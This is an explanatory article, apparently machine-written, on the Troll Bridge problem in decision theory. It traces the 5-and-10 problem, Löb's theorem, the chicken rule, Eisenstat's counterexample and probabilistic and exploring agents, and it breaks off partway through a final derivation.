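# The Troll Bridge problem: how a fix for spurious counterfactuals fails

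## The 5-and-10 problem and the chicken rule, up to 2015

Troll Bridge is a problem in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose actions. Sam Eisenstat found it, and Abram Demski presented it in 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. In the problem, an agent judges each action by what it can prove about the consequences. It comes to a bridge that is safe to cross, proves that crossing would destroy the bridge, and refuses to cross. Researchers care about the problem because the two standard fixes for an older puzzle about such agents, the 5-and-10 problem, both fail on it.

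In the older puzzle, the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should obviously take the ten. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this can go wrong for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Someone playing a video game is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to results. An agent inside its world has no such function. It is a program, its world is a larger program that contains it, and it will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if the program had returned something else.

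One answer uses plain logical implication. Let A be the action that the agent's program returns and U the payoff that the world's program returns. A proof-based agent has the source code of both programs. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A = a, then U = u" and takes the action with the highest proven u. Older texts call it a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out an advantage of this design in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the world or how many copies of it there are, because any proof about the consequences of its action must already take these facts into account.

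### What arithmetic can prove about itself

The agent needs a logic in which to search for proofs, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA can be used to reason about programs because formulas, proofs and programs can all be coded as numbers. "PA proves φ" is therefore itself a statement about numbers that PA can express, and logicians abbreviate it as □φ. With ⊥ for a contradiction, □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent.

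The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* list three facts about the box. If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ. If PA proves an implication and its antecedent, it proves the consequent, and PA can prove this about itself: □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). And PA can prove □φ → □□φ. A fourth principle, □φ → φ, looks just as harmless, since it amounts to trusting PA's proofs. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA can prove it only for those φ that it can prove anyway. With ⊢ for "proves", Löb's theorem reads:

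If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The proof uses a trick from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". A standard construction gives a sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → φ. Suppose □S. Then PA proves both □S → φ and □S, so it proves φ. This gives □S → □φ. Since □φ → φ by assumption, it follows that □S → φ, which is equivalent to S. PA has therefore proved S, so it also proves □S, and hence φ.

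Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is older, from 1931, but it drops out of Löb's in one line:

If PA is consistent, then PA does not prove ¬□⊥.

When φ is ⊥, □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore never rule out by proof that PA is inconsistent.

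Much of the work on proof-based agents came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Löb's theorem came up so often there that Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to it, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). According to the introduction, the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that occurs when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The 5-and-10 problem is the simplest example of this self-reference.

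### Taking the 5

Demski and Garrabrant give the two programs in a few lines:

```
U:  if A = 10, return 10
    if A = 5, return 5

A:  search for proofs of
      "(if A = 5 then U = x) and (if A = 10 then U = y)"
      with x and y among 0, 5, 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Each program can refer to its own code and the other's by a standard technique called quining. The agent takes the 5 only if it finds a proof that taking the 5 pays more. It doesn't pay more, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10.

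The agent takes the 5. Let φ be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose □φ, so that a proof of φ exists. If the search runs long enough, the agent finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, and returns 5.
2. Since A = 5, the world returns 5. The first half of φ is true.
3. Since A = 5, the statement A = 10 is false. In logic an implication with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true as well.
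4. Both halves hold, so φ holds.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing but the source code of two short programs, and PA can carry them out. So PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ.
7. A proof of φ therefore exists, the agent finds it, and the agent takes the 5.

Every step is correct. The claim that taking the 10 would yield nothing is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the 10, and it doesn't take the 10 because it has proved the claim. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They call the general problem a spurious counterfactual, which is a provable but intuitively wrong statement about what would happen if the agent took an action it doesn't take. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

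People can make equally absurd predictions without harm. Someone who knows she will take the ten might think of the five, "I'd have to be blind to take that". Her prediction is about the worse option, so she still takes the ten. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, and nothing in its reasoning corrects the error.

The example is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the program takes the 5 if it finds a certain proof and takes the 10 only by default. A fairer agent would look for proofs about what each action yields and take the better action. Its choice then depends on which proofs it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the genuine proofs are very short here. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world gets more complicated. If U is replaced with a program that behaves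 identically but is harder to analyse, the shortest proof is a spurious one again. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces the danger to what the agent knows about the order of its own search. For the fairer agent, the argument has to get from "a spurious proof exists" to "the agent will find it before any genuine one", and that step works only if PA can prove enough about the search order.

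### The chicken rule

An early defence was to cap the length of the proofs that the agent considers. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, disliked this because the cap is an arbitrary constant that nothing in the description of the world supplies. With no cap, on the other hand, the agent may stop at a silly proof before it reaches a serious one. His model gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reports correctly whether PA proves a given statement, and puts a new clause in front of the search:

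*If PA proves that A ≠ a for some action a, return a.*

Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. Vladimir Nesov had worked out the rule that April, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It sounds perverse. The point, though, is that the agent never has to carry out the threat:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take some action.
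2. The agent checks for such proofs before doing anything else, so it learns of this one and takes the action. (If PA had ruled out several actions, it takes the first on its list.)
3. PA has now proved something false, namely that the agent would not take the action it took.
4. If PA proves only truths, this cannot happen. So PA never proves of any action that the agent will not take it.

Step 4 relies on soundness, which means that the logic proves only true statements. This is a stronger property than consistency. Slepnev first wrote that the rule would make the logic inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected, because a logic can prove a false statement without proving a contradiction. If the agent has no oracle and instead searches up to some limit and then halts, the step needs only consistency. PA can verify the output of any halting program by tracing its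 execution, so it would prove both A = a and A ≠ a.

Suppose we add the rule to the agent with the two bills, and PA proves φ. From the code of U, PA also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10". Taking the 10 would then yield both 0 and 10, which is impossible, so PA proves A ≠ 10. The rule then makes the agent take the 10, and PA has proved a falsehood. So φ is not provable. The Löbian derivation fails at its first step, because □φ no longer implies that the agent returns 5. It implies instead that PA proves A ≠ 10, so the rule makes the agent take the 10 (unless PA also proves A ≠ 5, in which case PA is inconsistent). Without the spurious proof, the only proofs left are those based on the code of U, and the agent takes the 10.

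Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem. The first box always holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In his version, the predictor runs the agent's program. PA can prove from the world's code that taking only the second box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,000. If PA could also prove that taking only the second box gives $42, it could prove that the agent doesn't take only that box, and the chicken rule excludes such a proof. So the agent takes only the second box and gets the million, even though its program runs twice, once as predictor and once as player.

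### When an agent needs the rule

Benson-Tilsen was dissatisfied with the chicken rule. An agent that follows it deliberately undermines its own self-knowledge, and might not keep the rule if it could edit its own code. He therefore asked whether a simple agent could do without it.

Benson-Tilsen's agents have finitely many actions and an oracle for PA. For each action, the agent knows a fixed list of possible payoffs and goes down it until it reaches one that PA proves the action would yield. It records that payoff. After doing this for every action, it takes the one with the highest recorded payoff. The setting is as easy as possible for the agent, since the payoff depends only on the action taken and PA can prove the true payoff of each action. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for each action, such an agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. If PA proves a wrong payoff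 for an action as well as the right one, it proves that the agent won't take that action. By the false-antecedent rule, PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the agent stops at the first.

Suppose the list for the ten-dollar bill starts with 0 and the list for the five-dollar bill starts with 5. If PA proves A ≠ 10, the agent records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five. So □(A ≠ 10) implies A ≠ 10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves A ≠ 10. The agent would take the five even if the other bill were worth a million. To guarantee the best action in every such world, the list for every action must start with the best conceivable payoff. With lists like these, if PA proved that the agent will not take some action, the agent would record the best payoff for that action, and would take either it or another action with the same recorded payoff. Assuming PA is sound, the agent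 cannot take the action that PA ruled out, because PA would then have proved a falsehood. If it takes another action, the payoff it recorded for that action is correct, so it really gets the best payoff. Searching from the best payoff down is thus a way of playing chicken, and Benson-Tilsen titles his corollary "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win".

Around the same time, the explicit rule was disappearing from the newer models. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) restated the proof-based agent in provability logic, where □ means "it is provable that". (cousin_it is Slepnev's pseudonym, and 2017 is the date of a repost; readers were commenting on the piece by November 2014.) Benja Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* works through the translation in a small case. Let A now stand for "the agent takes the first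 action" and U for "the payoff is 10 and not 5". The agent takes the first action exactly when it can prove that doing so brings the 10, so A is equivalent to □(A → U). In this world the payoff is 10 exactly when the agent takes the first action, so U is equivalent to A. Substituting A for U gives □(A → A), which is true, so the agent takes the first action.

The general version, modal UDT, goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries the actions in order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If nothing is provable, it takes a default action. Modal UDT has no chicken clause, and cousin_it commented that he no longer remembered why they had needed one. Fallenstein guessed that they had needed it because the 2011 model looked for only one payoff per action. Demski noted that the rule was still implicit, since an agent that can prove it won't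 take an action can also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and so will want to take it.

The implicit rule is slightly weaker than the explicit one. As Fallenstein explains in *Third-person counterfactuals*, modal UDT can sometimes prove that it will not take an action. When it does, some action provably leads to the best outcome, so the search ends in its first round, and the agent gets that outcome because the proof system is sound. Spurious proofs may therefore exist, but only when the agent still gets the best outcome.

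This is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's corollary, which covers agents that work through a known list of payoffs for each action, in a world where PA can prove every true payoff. The corollary singles out the lists that start with the highest payoff. Modal UDT, which covers problems with finitely many actions and outcomes expressible in provability logic, is designed to start with the highest payoff.

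The guarantee holds only for an agent reasoning about *itself*. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) use proof-based UDT to evaluate a trivial program that always returns Low, where the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that returning Med would yield 3. If the method considers Med before High, it selects Med as the program's best option. The trivial program doesn't follow the chicken rule, so nothing prevents spurious proofs about it.

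### Evidence and causes

Two philosophical theories of what "would happen" recur in the later arguments. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by what you would expect if you learned that you had taken it. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges it only by what it would cause. For example, people who have just been to a hospital are ill more often than people who haven't. Someone who applied EDT to that statistic alone would stay away, because going would be bad news about their health. Someone who applied CDT would go, since the visit doesn't cause the illness and may help to cure it. Demski uses "CDT" more broadly, for any theory with a separate notion of counterfactuals, whether causal or logical.

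Neither theory settles the 5-and-10 problem. EDT uses the conditional probability P(outcome | action), which is P(outcome and action) divided by P(action). If the agent is certain that it will not take the action, this is 0/0. A chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it assigns probability zero, can help here as well. But Benson-Tilsen warned that in the best framework then available, this might raise the probability only to an infinitesimal. CDT needs a causal diagram in which the agent's action is a single node that one can set by hand, and Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody knows how to draw such a diagram for an agent made of transistors.

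By early 2015, researchers thought that the chicken rule, whether explicit or implicit, kept spurious proofs from doing harm, at least when an agent reasoned about itself. A counterexample would soon undermine that belief. Everyone agreed that the field still lacked a general account of logical counterfactuals, that is, of what would follow if a program returned something other than what it does return. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory one existed.

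## From a 2015 counterexample to the Troll Bridge of 2019

The chicken rule blocks the spurious proofs that come from refuting an action, so whatever PA can still prove quickly about an action might be genuine. At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than any proof of "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ, meaning that ψ would have happened if φ had been true.

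Garrabrant left the conjecture informal on purpose. He gave examples instead of defining "legitimate" and "much shorter" or fixing a proof system. In Newcomb's problem, "the second box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who takes only one. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false. After many failed attempts to find a counterexample, they nicknamed it the trolljecture.

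### Eisenstat's counterexample

Eisenstat soon found one. He gives it in its simplest form in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (Eisenstat, 2015):

```
U:  if A = 1 and PA is consistent, return 10
    if A = 1 and PA is inconsistent, return 0
    if A = 2, return 5

A:  if PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10", return 1
    otherwise, return 2
```

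The agent reasons much as modal UDT does, but it needs only one search, because action 2 obviously yields 5. Since PA is in fact consistent, action 1 would yield 10. The agent cannot prove this, because PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it takes action 2. So far there is nothing odd about the example. But PA also proves that action 1 would yield 0:

1. Add to PA the assumption that A = 1 and U ≠ 0, and call the resulting theory T.
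2. In T, it follows that PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would yield 0.
3. It also follows that the agent's search succeeded, since the agent returns 1 in no other case. So PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10".
4. PA can verify a successful search. So PA also proves A = 1, and hence U = 10.
5. PA therefore proves everything that T adds to it. Adding something PA already proves cannot create a contradiction, so if PA is consistent, T is too.
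6. T has now proved its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem applies to T as well as to PA, so T is inconsistent.
7. This means that PA refutes the assumption in step 1. In other words, PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 0".

PA has no proof of the opposite statement, "if A = 1 then U ≠ 0". PA proves that if it is inconsistent, and so proves everything, the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. If PA also proved the opposite statement, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do. Only "if A = 1 then U = 0" has a proof, so it is legitimate by the trolljecture. By the same argument, the trolljecture implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

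Eisenstat argues that even if the case is too strange for us to be sure whether action 1 would yield 10 or 0, we should be surprised by a theory that is certain of the 0. The example also works when both proofs exist. If the agent searches only for proofs up to length n, PA can prove "if A = 1 then U = 10" by simulating the agent and showing that it doesn't take action 1, but any such proof is longer than n. The argument for 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n.

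Eisenstat locates the mistake in step 3, where the proof reasons backwards from action 1 to its cause, the success of the search. This is logically valid, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent took action 1. He compares it with causal reasoning in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. To predict the effect of intervening on a variable, one first cuts the arrows leading into it, so that the change can affect only variables downstream. His example shows that logic had no good equivalent of this cut.

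Fallenstein had already published a similar counterexample to the chicken rule itself. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it yields 0. Suppose PA proves that action 1 yields 0, and modal UDT takes action 1 anyway. It would do so only because it had found a proof that action 1 yields 10 or 5. From these two conflicting proofs, PA can prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, so the payoff is indeed 0. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that action 1 yields 0. The agent takes action 2, although action 1 would have given it 10.

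Fallenstein contrasted this with a problem that rewards one action if PA is consistent and the other if it is not. In that problem, the agent can prove nothing about either action and falls back on its default, which seems excusable. In the chicken example, the agent appears to know exactly what each action leads to, and nothing alerts it to the error.

Patrick LaVictoire tried to save the trolljecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. He proposed reasoning from a theory S that contains PA, the consistency of PA and the false statement that the agent takes action 1. S is inconsistent and so proves everything, but some proofs are much shorter than others. If d(φ) is the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, the value of φ is d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)), which is close to 1 when φ is much easier to prove than its negation.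 This gives the right answer for Eisenstat's example, because U = 10 follows almost immediately from the code, whereas the proof of U = 0 has to use Gödel's theorem. Eisenstat then found a counterexample to the new version too, in a variant that assumes PA's soundness. It uses a statement X that is hard to prove and hard to refute. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and the agent takes a only if it finds a short proof that a yields 10. "The agent takes a" therefore implies that such a proof exists, and soundness then implies that a yields 10. This argument is short even when X is false, and like the earlier one, it infers a mathematical fact from the action that the fact was supposed to cause.

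### The bridge and the troll

Eisenstat's post contains the whole later problem except the story about the bridge. In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski writes that the mathematics without the story had been hard to understand, and hard to find by searching for "troll bridge". He credits Eisenstat with all the results and thinks, but is not sure, that the story came from "Tsvi", presumably Benson-Tilsen.

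An agent wants to get across a river. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if, and only if, the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion. For an agent that relies on PA, the troll checks whether PA is inconsistent:

```
U:  if A = cross and PA is inconsistent, return -10
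    if A = cross and PA is consistent, return +10
    otherwise, return 0

A:  if PA proves "if A = cross then U = +10", cross
    otherwise, don't cross
```

These are the two programs from 2015 with different payoffs. Demski's agent is a full proof-based agent, the kind that gets the original 5-and-10 problem right, but the simple agent is enough to show how the argument works.

Write C for "the agent crosses" and B for "if C then U = −10". Demski proves B with Löb's theorem where Eisenstat used Gödel's. PA can reason as follows:

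1. Suppose □B, so that PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that C is true.
3. The agent crosses only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "if C then U = +10".
4. PA can verify that the search succeeds and that the agent then crosses. So PA proves C.
5. From steps 1 and 4, PA proves U = −10. From steps 3 and 4, PA proves U = +10. So PA is inconsistent.
6. The agent has crossed and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
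7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if C then U = −10, which is B. So PA ⊢ □B → B.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ B.

If PA also proved that crossing yields +10, the agent would cross and PA would be inconsistent, as in step 5. PA is consistent, so the agent finds no such proof. It stays off the bridge and gets 0, although it could have crossed safely and got 10.

The chicken rule doesn't help here, because PA never proves that the agent won't cross. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that crossing yields +10, and the agent would then cross. A proof that the agent doesn't cross would therefore also prove that PA is consistent. Together with B, this means PA can prove that the agent crosses exactly when PA is inconsistent, even though crossing doesn't cause the inconsistency.

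### Two gaps in the published proof

The 2019 post leaves out step 4. It goes straight from the two conflicting proofs to an inconsistency, on the grounds that −10 would equal +10. But both proofs are about what happens if the agent crosses, so by themselves they show only that it doesn't cross. That was enough in Fallenstein's problem, where the penalty depends on such a proof. Demski's troll requires a contradiction, and PA reaches one only because it can also prove that the agent does cross. Readers worked this out in the comments on *Troll Bridge*.

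Another commenter found a more serious gap. Demski assumes first that the agent crosses (C) and then that PA proves B. He derives B and applies Löb's theorem while the first assumption is still open. He has shown only C → (□B → B), but the theorem requires an unconditional proof of □B → B. In general, one cannot infer A → B from A → (□B → B). If one could, A could be the statement □B → B, which makes the premise trivially true, and PA would prove (□B → B) → B for every B. When B is a contradiction, this is equivalent to the statement that PA is inconsistent, so PA would prove its own inconsistency.

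Reversing the order of the two assumptions, as in the derivation above, closes the gap, because step 7 discharges the assumption that the agent crosses before the proof uses Löb's theorem. B already begins with "if C", so adding another "if C" changes nothing, and C → (□B → B) is equivalent to □B → B. The commenter suggested instead reading the box as provability from PA with C as an extra axiom, which is equivalent for this B. Demski's proof for an exploring agent, later in the same post, already has the assumptions in the right order.

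### Does it matter what the agent does by default?

A commenter named Stuart objected that the result depends on the last line of the agent's program. If the agent crosses by default, crossing no longer shows that it has proved anything, and step 3 fails.

Demski answered that it would be worrying enough if an agent's good sense depended on its default action, since nobody knows how to choose the right default in advance. He also suggested changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. He had not checked this version in detail, but the proof is easy to adapt. Suppose □B holds and the agent crosses. If it crosses because it has proved that crossing yields +10, PA is inconsistent and the bridge blows up as before. If it crosses by default, the bridge blows up under the new rule. Either way □B implies B, so PA proves B by Löb's theorem.

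Demski thinks each decision theory should face a troll that uses a definition of "dumb reason" the theory's own supporters would accept. Adapting the troll to its victim may seem unfair, but someone who thinks agents should act on proofs can hardly deny that an inconsistent logic is a bad basis for a decision.

However, the change weakens Demski's case against the agent's reasoning. Against the new troll, the agent no longer has to link crossing to the inconsistency of PA, so Demski can't object that the agent believes it controls whether PA is consistent. He can still object that it expects an explosion because of a circular argument.

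### Is the agent wrong to expect an explosion?

Demski faults the agent for being certain that the bridge would blow up. It should be unsure, but it reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't blame it for staying off, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs can never establish that. It would have stayed off even if it had been unable to prove anything about crossing.

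Some supporters of proof-based decision theory accept that last description and see nothing wrong with it. Demski thinks that whether Troll Bridge counts against the theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think that it controls the consistency of PA. One reader suggested the agent might argue that if you saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, you would have to conclude that PA was inconsistent. In the same way, if the agent's source code implies that it won't do something, the agent would make PA inconsistent by doing it. Demski replied that this confuses PA with the world. An agent that uses PA can prove that the ball won't both stop and keep rolling, so it is sure that the world is consistent and unsure only about PA. He had no direct objection to the idea of control, but he found it absurd to be certain of the explosion and pointed out that this way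 of thinking leads to poor results.

Another reader argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge *should* expect an explosion, because the agent's logic must have failed. But the agent itself, while deciding, should consider only what its action would cause, and its action doesn't control whether its logic is consistent. Demski agreed, and Eisenstat had made the same diagnosis in 2015. In an early comment on his own counterexample, Eisenstat had considered the explanation that PA can't prove its own consistency. He was not satisfied with it, because it would explain why PA proved nothing about the outcome of action 1, but not why PA proved that the outcome would be bad.

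A ban on backwards reasoning would have drawbacks too. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when PA proves that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that the bridge is safe, so the bridge is safe. A commenter pointed out that the ban would rule out this argument, which seems reasonable. The agent doesn't need the argument here, because the bridge's safety follows from Löb's theorem without any mention of the agent's action. But the example shows that reasoning from an action to its cause doesn't always lead to absurd conclusions.

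Gurkenglas, another commenter, thought the agent's reasoning looked sane when rephrased. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem means that it is inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. The agent therefore should not cross. This is essentially Eisenstat's original proof in everyday language. Unlike Demski's version, it never supposes that PA has already proved crossing to be bad, so it is harder to call circular. It still involves self-reference, but inside Gödel's theorem, which nobody in the debate disputes.

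Demski accepted the paraphrase and conceded that the reasoning was not obviously pathological, but he didn't think it was obviously sane either. He gave an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides against it. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence about her own skill before she has worked out what it would achieve.

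In the exchange that followed, a reader pointed out that such evidence can be good. If a player's skill varies from day to day and her last few moves were bad, she should be wary of plans that require precise play. Demski agreed and conceded that the troll-bridge reasoning makes sense if it is like this. He still rejected the argument that a move is bad because she would play badly after it, and that she would play badly after it because only a bad player would make it. Here the player has no independent reason to think that the move is bad.

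He admitted that there may be such a reason for the proof-based agent. It cannot know that crossing is safe, and it takes only risks it has proved worthwhile, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong with its logic. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that weighs probabilities, because it could cross as a calculated risk.

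## Probability, exploration and logical induction, 2017 to 2019

An agent that weighs risks should find it easy to decide whether to cross the troll's bridge. If it assigns probability p to the bridge being safe, crossing has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 and staying off has a value of 0, so it should cross whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.99, the expected value of crossing is 9.8.

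It is hard to explain where p comes from. The bridge is safe if PA is consistent, but that is a mathematical question, and ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

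### Betting on mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces a method for putting probabilities on unproved statements, using an imagined stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the statement's probability. A slow process proves theorems one after another while traders, which are programs, buy and sell shares. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

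Garrabrant and colleagues show that an algorithm can compute such prices, though far too slowly for practical use. The prices often become reasonable before a proof settles the claim. If nobody can predict the late digits of π efficiently, for example, the inductor learns to assign about 10% to the claim that the nth digit is a 7. An inductor that reasons about PA also comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of any length you can compute. But its probability that PA is consistent always stays strictly between 0 and 1, which looks like the kind of doubt an agent at the bridge needs.

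Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) chooses the action with the best conditional expectation according to a logical inductor. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant showed that it can fail on a much simpler problem, a version of the 5-and-10 problem in which one trader starts with most of the money in the market. This trader bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the 5, and that something bad will happen if it takes the 10. The other traders are too poor to move the prices much, so the agent believes these predictions and takes the 5. The first bet is then correct, and the second is void because the agent didn't take the 10. The rich trader has lost no money, so it can do the same thing in every later round.

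This spurious counterfactual arises without a spurious proof. The false belief about the 10 survives because the agent never tests it. A commenter pointed out that the example is easy to repair, because the agent takes the 10 if its inductor gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved and respects simple logical relations between statements. But the example only stands in for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to generalise from experience.

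Garrabrant's solution was to have the agent explore by occasionally taking each action at random. The bets about the 10 are then sometimes settled, and the rich trader loses money on them, so the agent learns to take the 10 in all but a small fraction of rounds. He saw two problems with this solution. An agent that makes many decisions may not survive even rare random mistakes. More seriously, the agent can now take the same action either because it looks best or because it is exploring, and the consequences may differ.

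He illustrated this with a variant in which the agent gets a reward for taking the 10 and a much bigger one if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. When it explores, the agent finds that its choice doesn't affect the prediction and that taking the 10 always earns more reward. It settles on the 10 and misses the bigger reward. A troll can exploit the same gap by punishing only exploratory crossings or only deliberate ones.

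### Smoking and crossing

LIDT is a form of EDT, since it judges actions by conditional expectations. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski suggests that the proof-based agent is a kind of EDT agent too. He compares its problem with Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In Smoking Lesion, a lesion makes some people inclined to smoke and tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent that would enjoy smoking refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

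In Troll Bridge, the inconsistency of PA corresponds to the lesion. It would make both the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge. The agent doesn't cross because crossing would be a bad sign, just as the EDT agent doesn't smoke. Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because he was never satisfied with how the original smoking lesion problem was set up.

He groups the two theories together because both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent already knows and seeing what follows, as if the action were an observation. But the analogy alone doesn't refute EDT, and he adds that readers shouldn't be convinced until they have seen a real EDT agent fail on Troll Bridge.

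### The probabilistic version

That agent has a probability distribution P that respects logic, so P gives probability zero to anything PA refutes and probability one to anything PA proves. For now, suppose also that the agent knows every consequence of PA's axioms. The programs are:

```
A:  if P(cross) = 0, cross
    if P(don't cross) = 0, don't cross
    otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility
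      (if they are equal, don't cross)

U:  if A = cross because P(cross) = 0, return -10
    if A = cross for any other reason, return +10
    otherwise, return 0
```

The agent's first two clauses are a chicken rule, which keeps its conditional expectations defined. The troll regards crossing under the first clause as crossing for a dumb reason. The agent can't rule out that this clause will apply, because an inconsistent PA refutes every statement, including the statement that the agent crosses.

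Let B again be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose □B, so that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It did so either because P(cross) = 0 or because crossing had the higher expected utility.
3. P respects logic, so by step 1 the agent is certain that crossing yields −10. It is also certain that not crossing yields 0. If both expectations are defined, crossing has the lower one.
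4. So the agent crossed because P(cross) = 0.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, then U = −10, which is B. So PA ⊢ □B → B.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ B.

The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and doesn't cross. If it had crossed because crossing looked better, it would have got 10.

The calculation with p = 0.99 doesn't apply. The agent may well give probability 0.99 to the first clause not applying, but EDT uses the probability *given that the agent crosses*. Once PA has proved B, it can also prove that the agent crosses only under the first clause, so an explosion is certain given that the agent crosses.

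For the same reason, the size of the loss hardly matters. Suppose an explosion means a loss of only 0.000001. An agent that weighed the risk would cross if it thought the bridge had even a one-in-a-million chance of being safe. Demski's agent still refuses, because it treats the loss as certain and gets 0 for staying off. Demski excused the proof-based agent for staying off, but he regards this agent's refusal as an outright mistake.

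The rule for ties doesn't matter much either. If the agent crosses when the two actions look equally good, the troll can blow up the bridge in that case too, and the same proof still works.

### From the chicken rule to exploration

The frustrating thing is that the agent could simply cross and find out that the bridge is safe. Forcing it to explore seems to guarantee this. But Demski argues that exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule, and he connects them in small steps:

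- If you prove that you won't take an action, take it.
- If you give an action probability zero, take it.
- If you give an action probability less than some small ε, take it.
- Take each action at random with probability ε.

The proof rule and the probability-zero rule are the same if P assigns probability zero to exactly the statements that PA refutes. Raising the threshold from zero to ε makes sense because an agent has little experience of actions it almost never takes, so its expectations about them may be poor even where they are defined. Random exploration then depends on an outside source of chance instead of the agent's beliefs. All four rules keep every action possible so that the agent can reason sensibly about it or learn from trying it.

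If crossing under the chicken rule is a dumb reason, then so is crossing at random. The troll for an exploring agent therefore blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent. The agent plays many rounds and learns as it goes. In a few rounds, it flips a coin to decide whether to cross. In the rest, it follows the three clauses above, except that it breaks ties at random. For any given round, PA can reason as follows:

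1. Suppose □B, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. PA proves that crossing yields −10 and that not crossing yields 0. The agent's expectations match these values if they are defined, so it didn't cross because crossing looked better.
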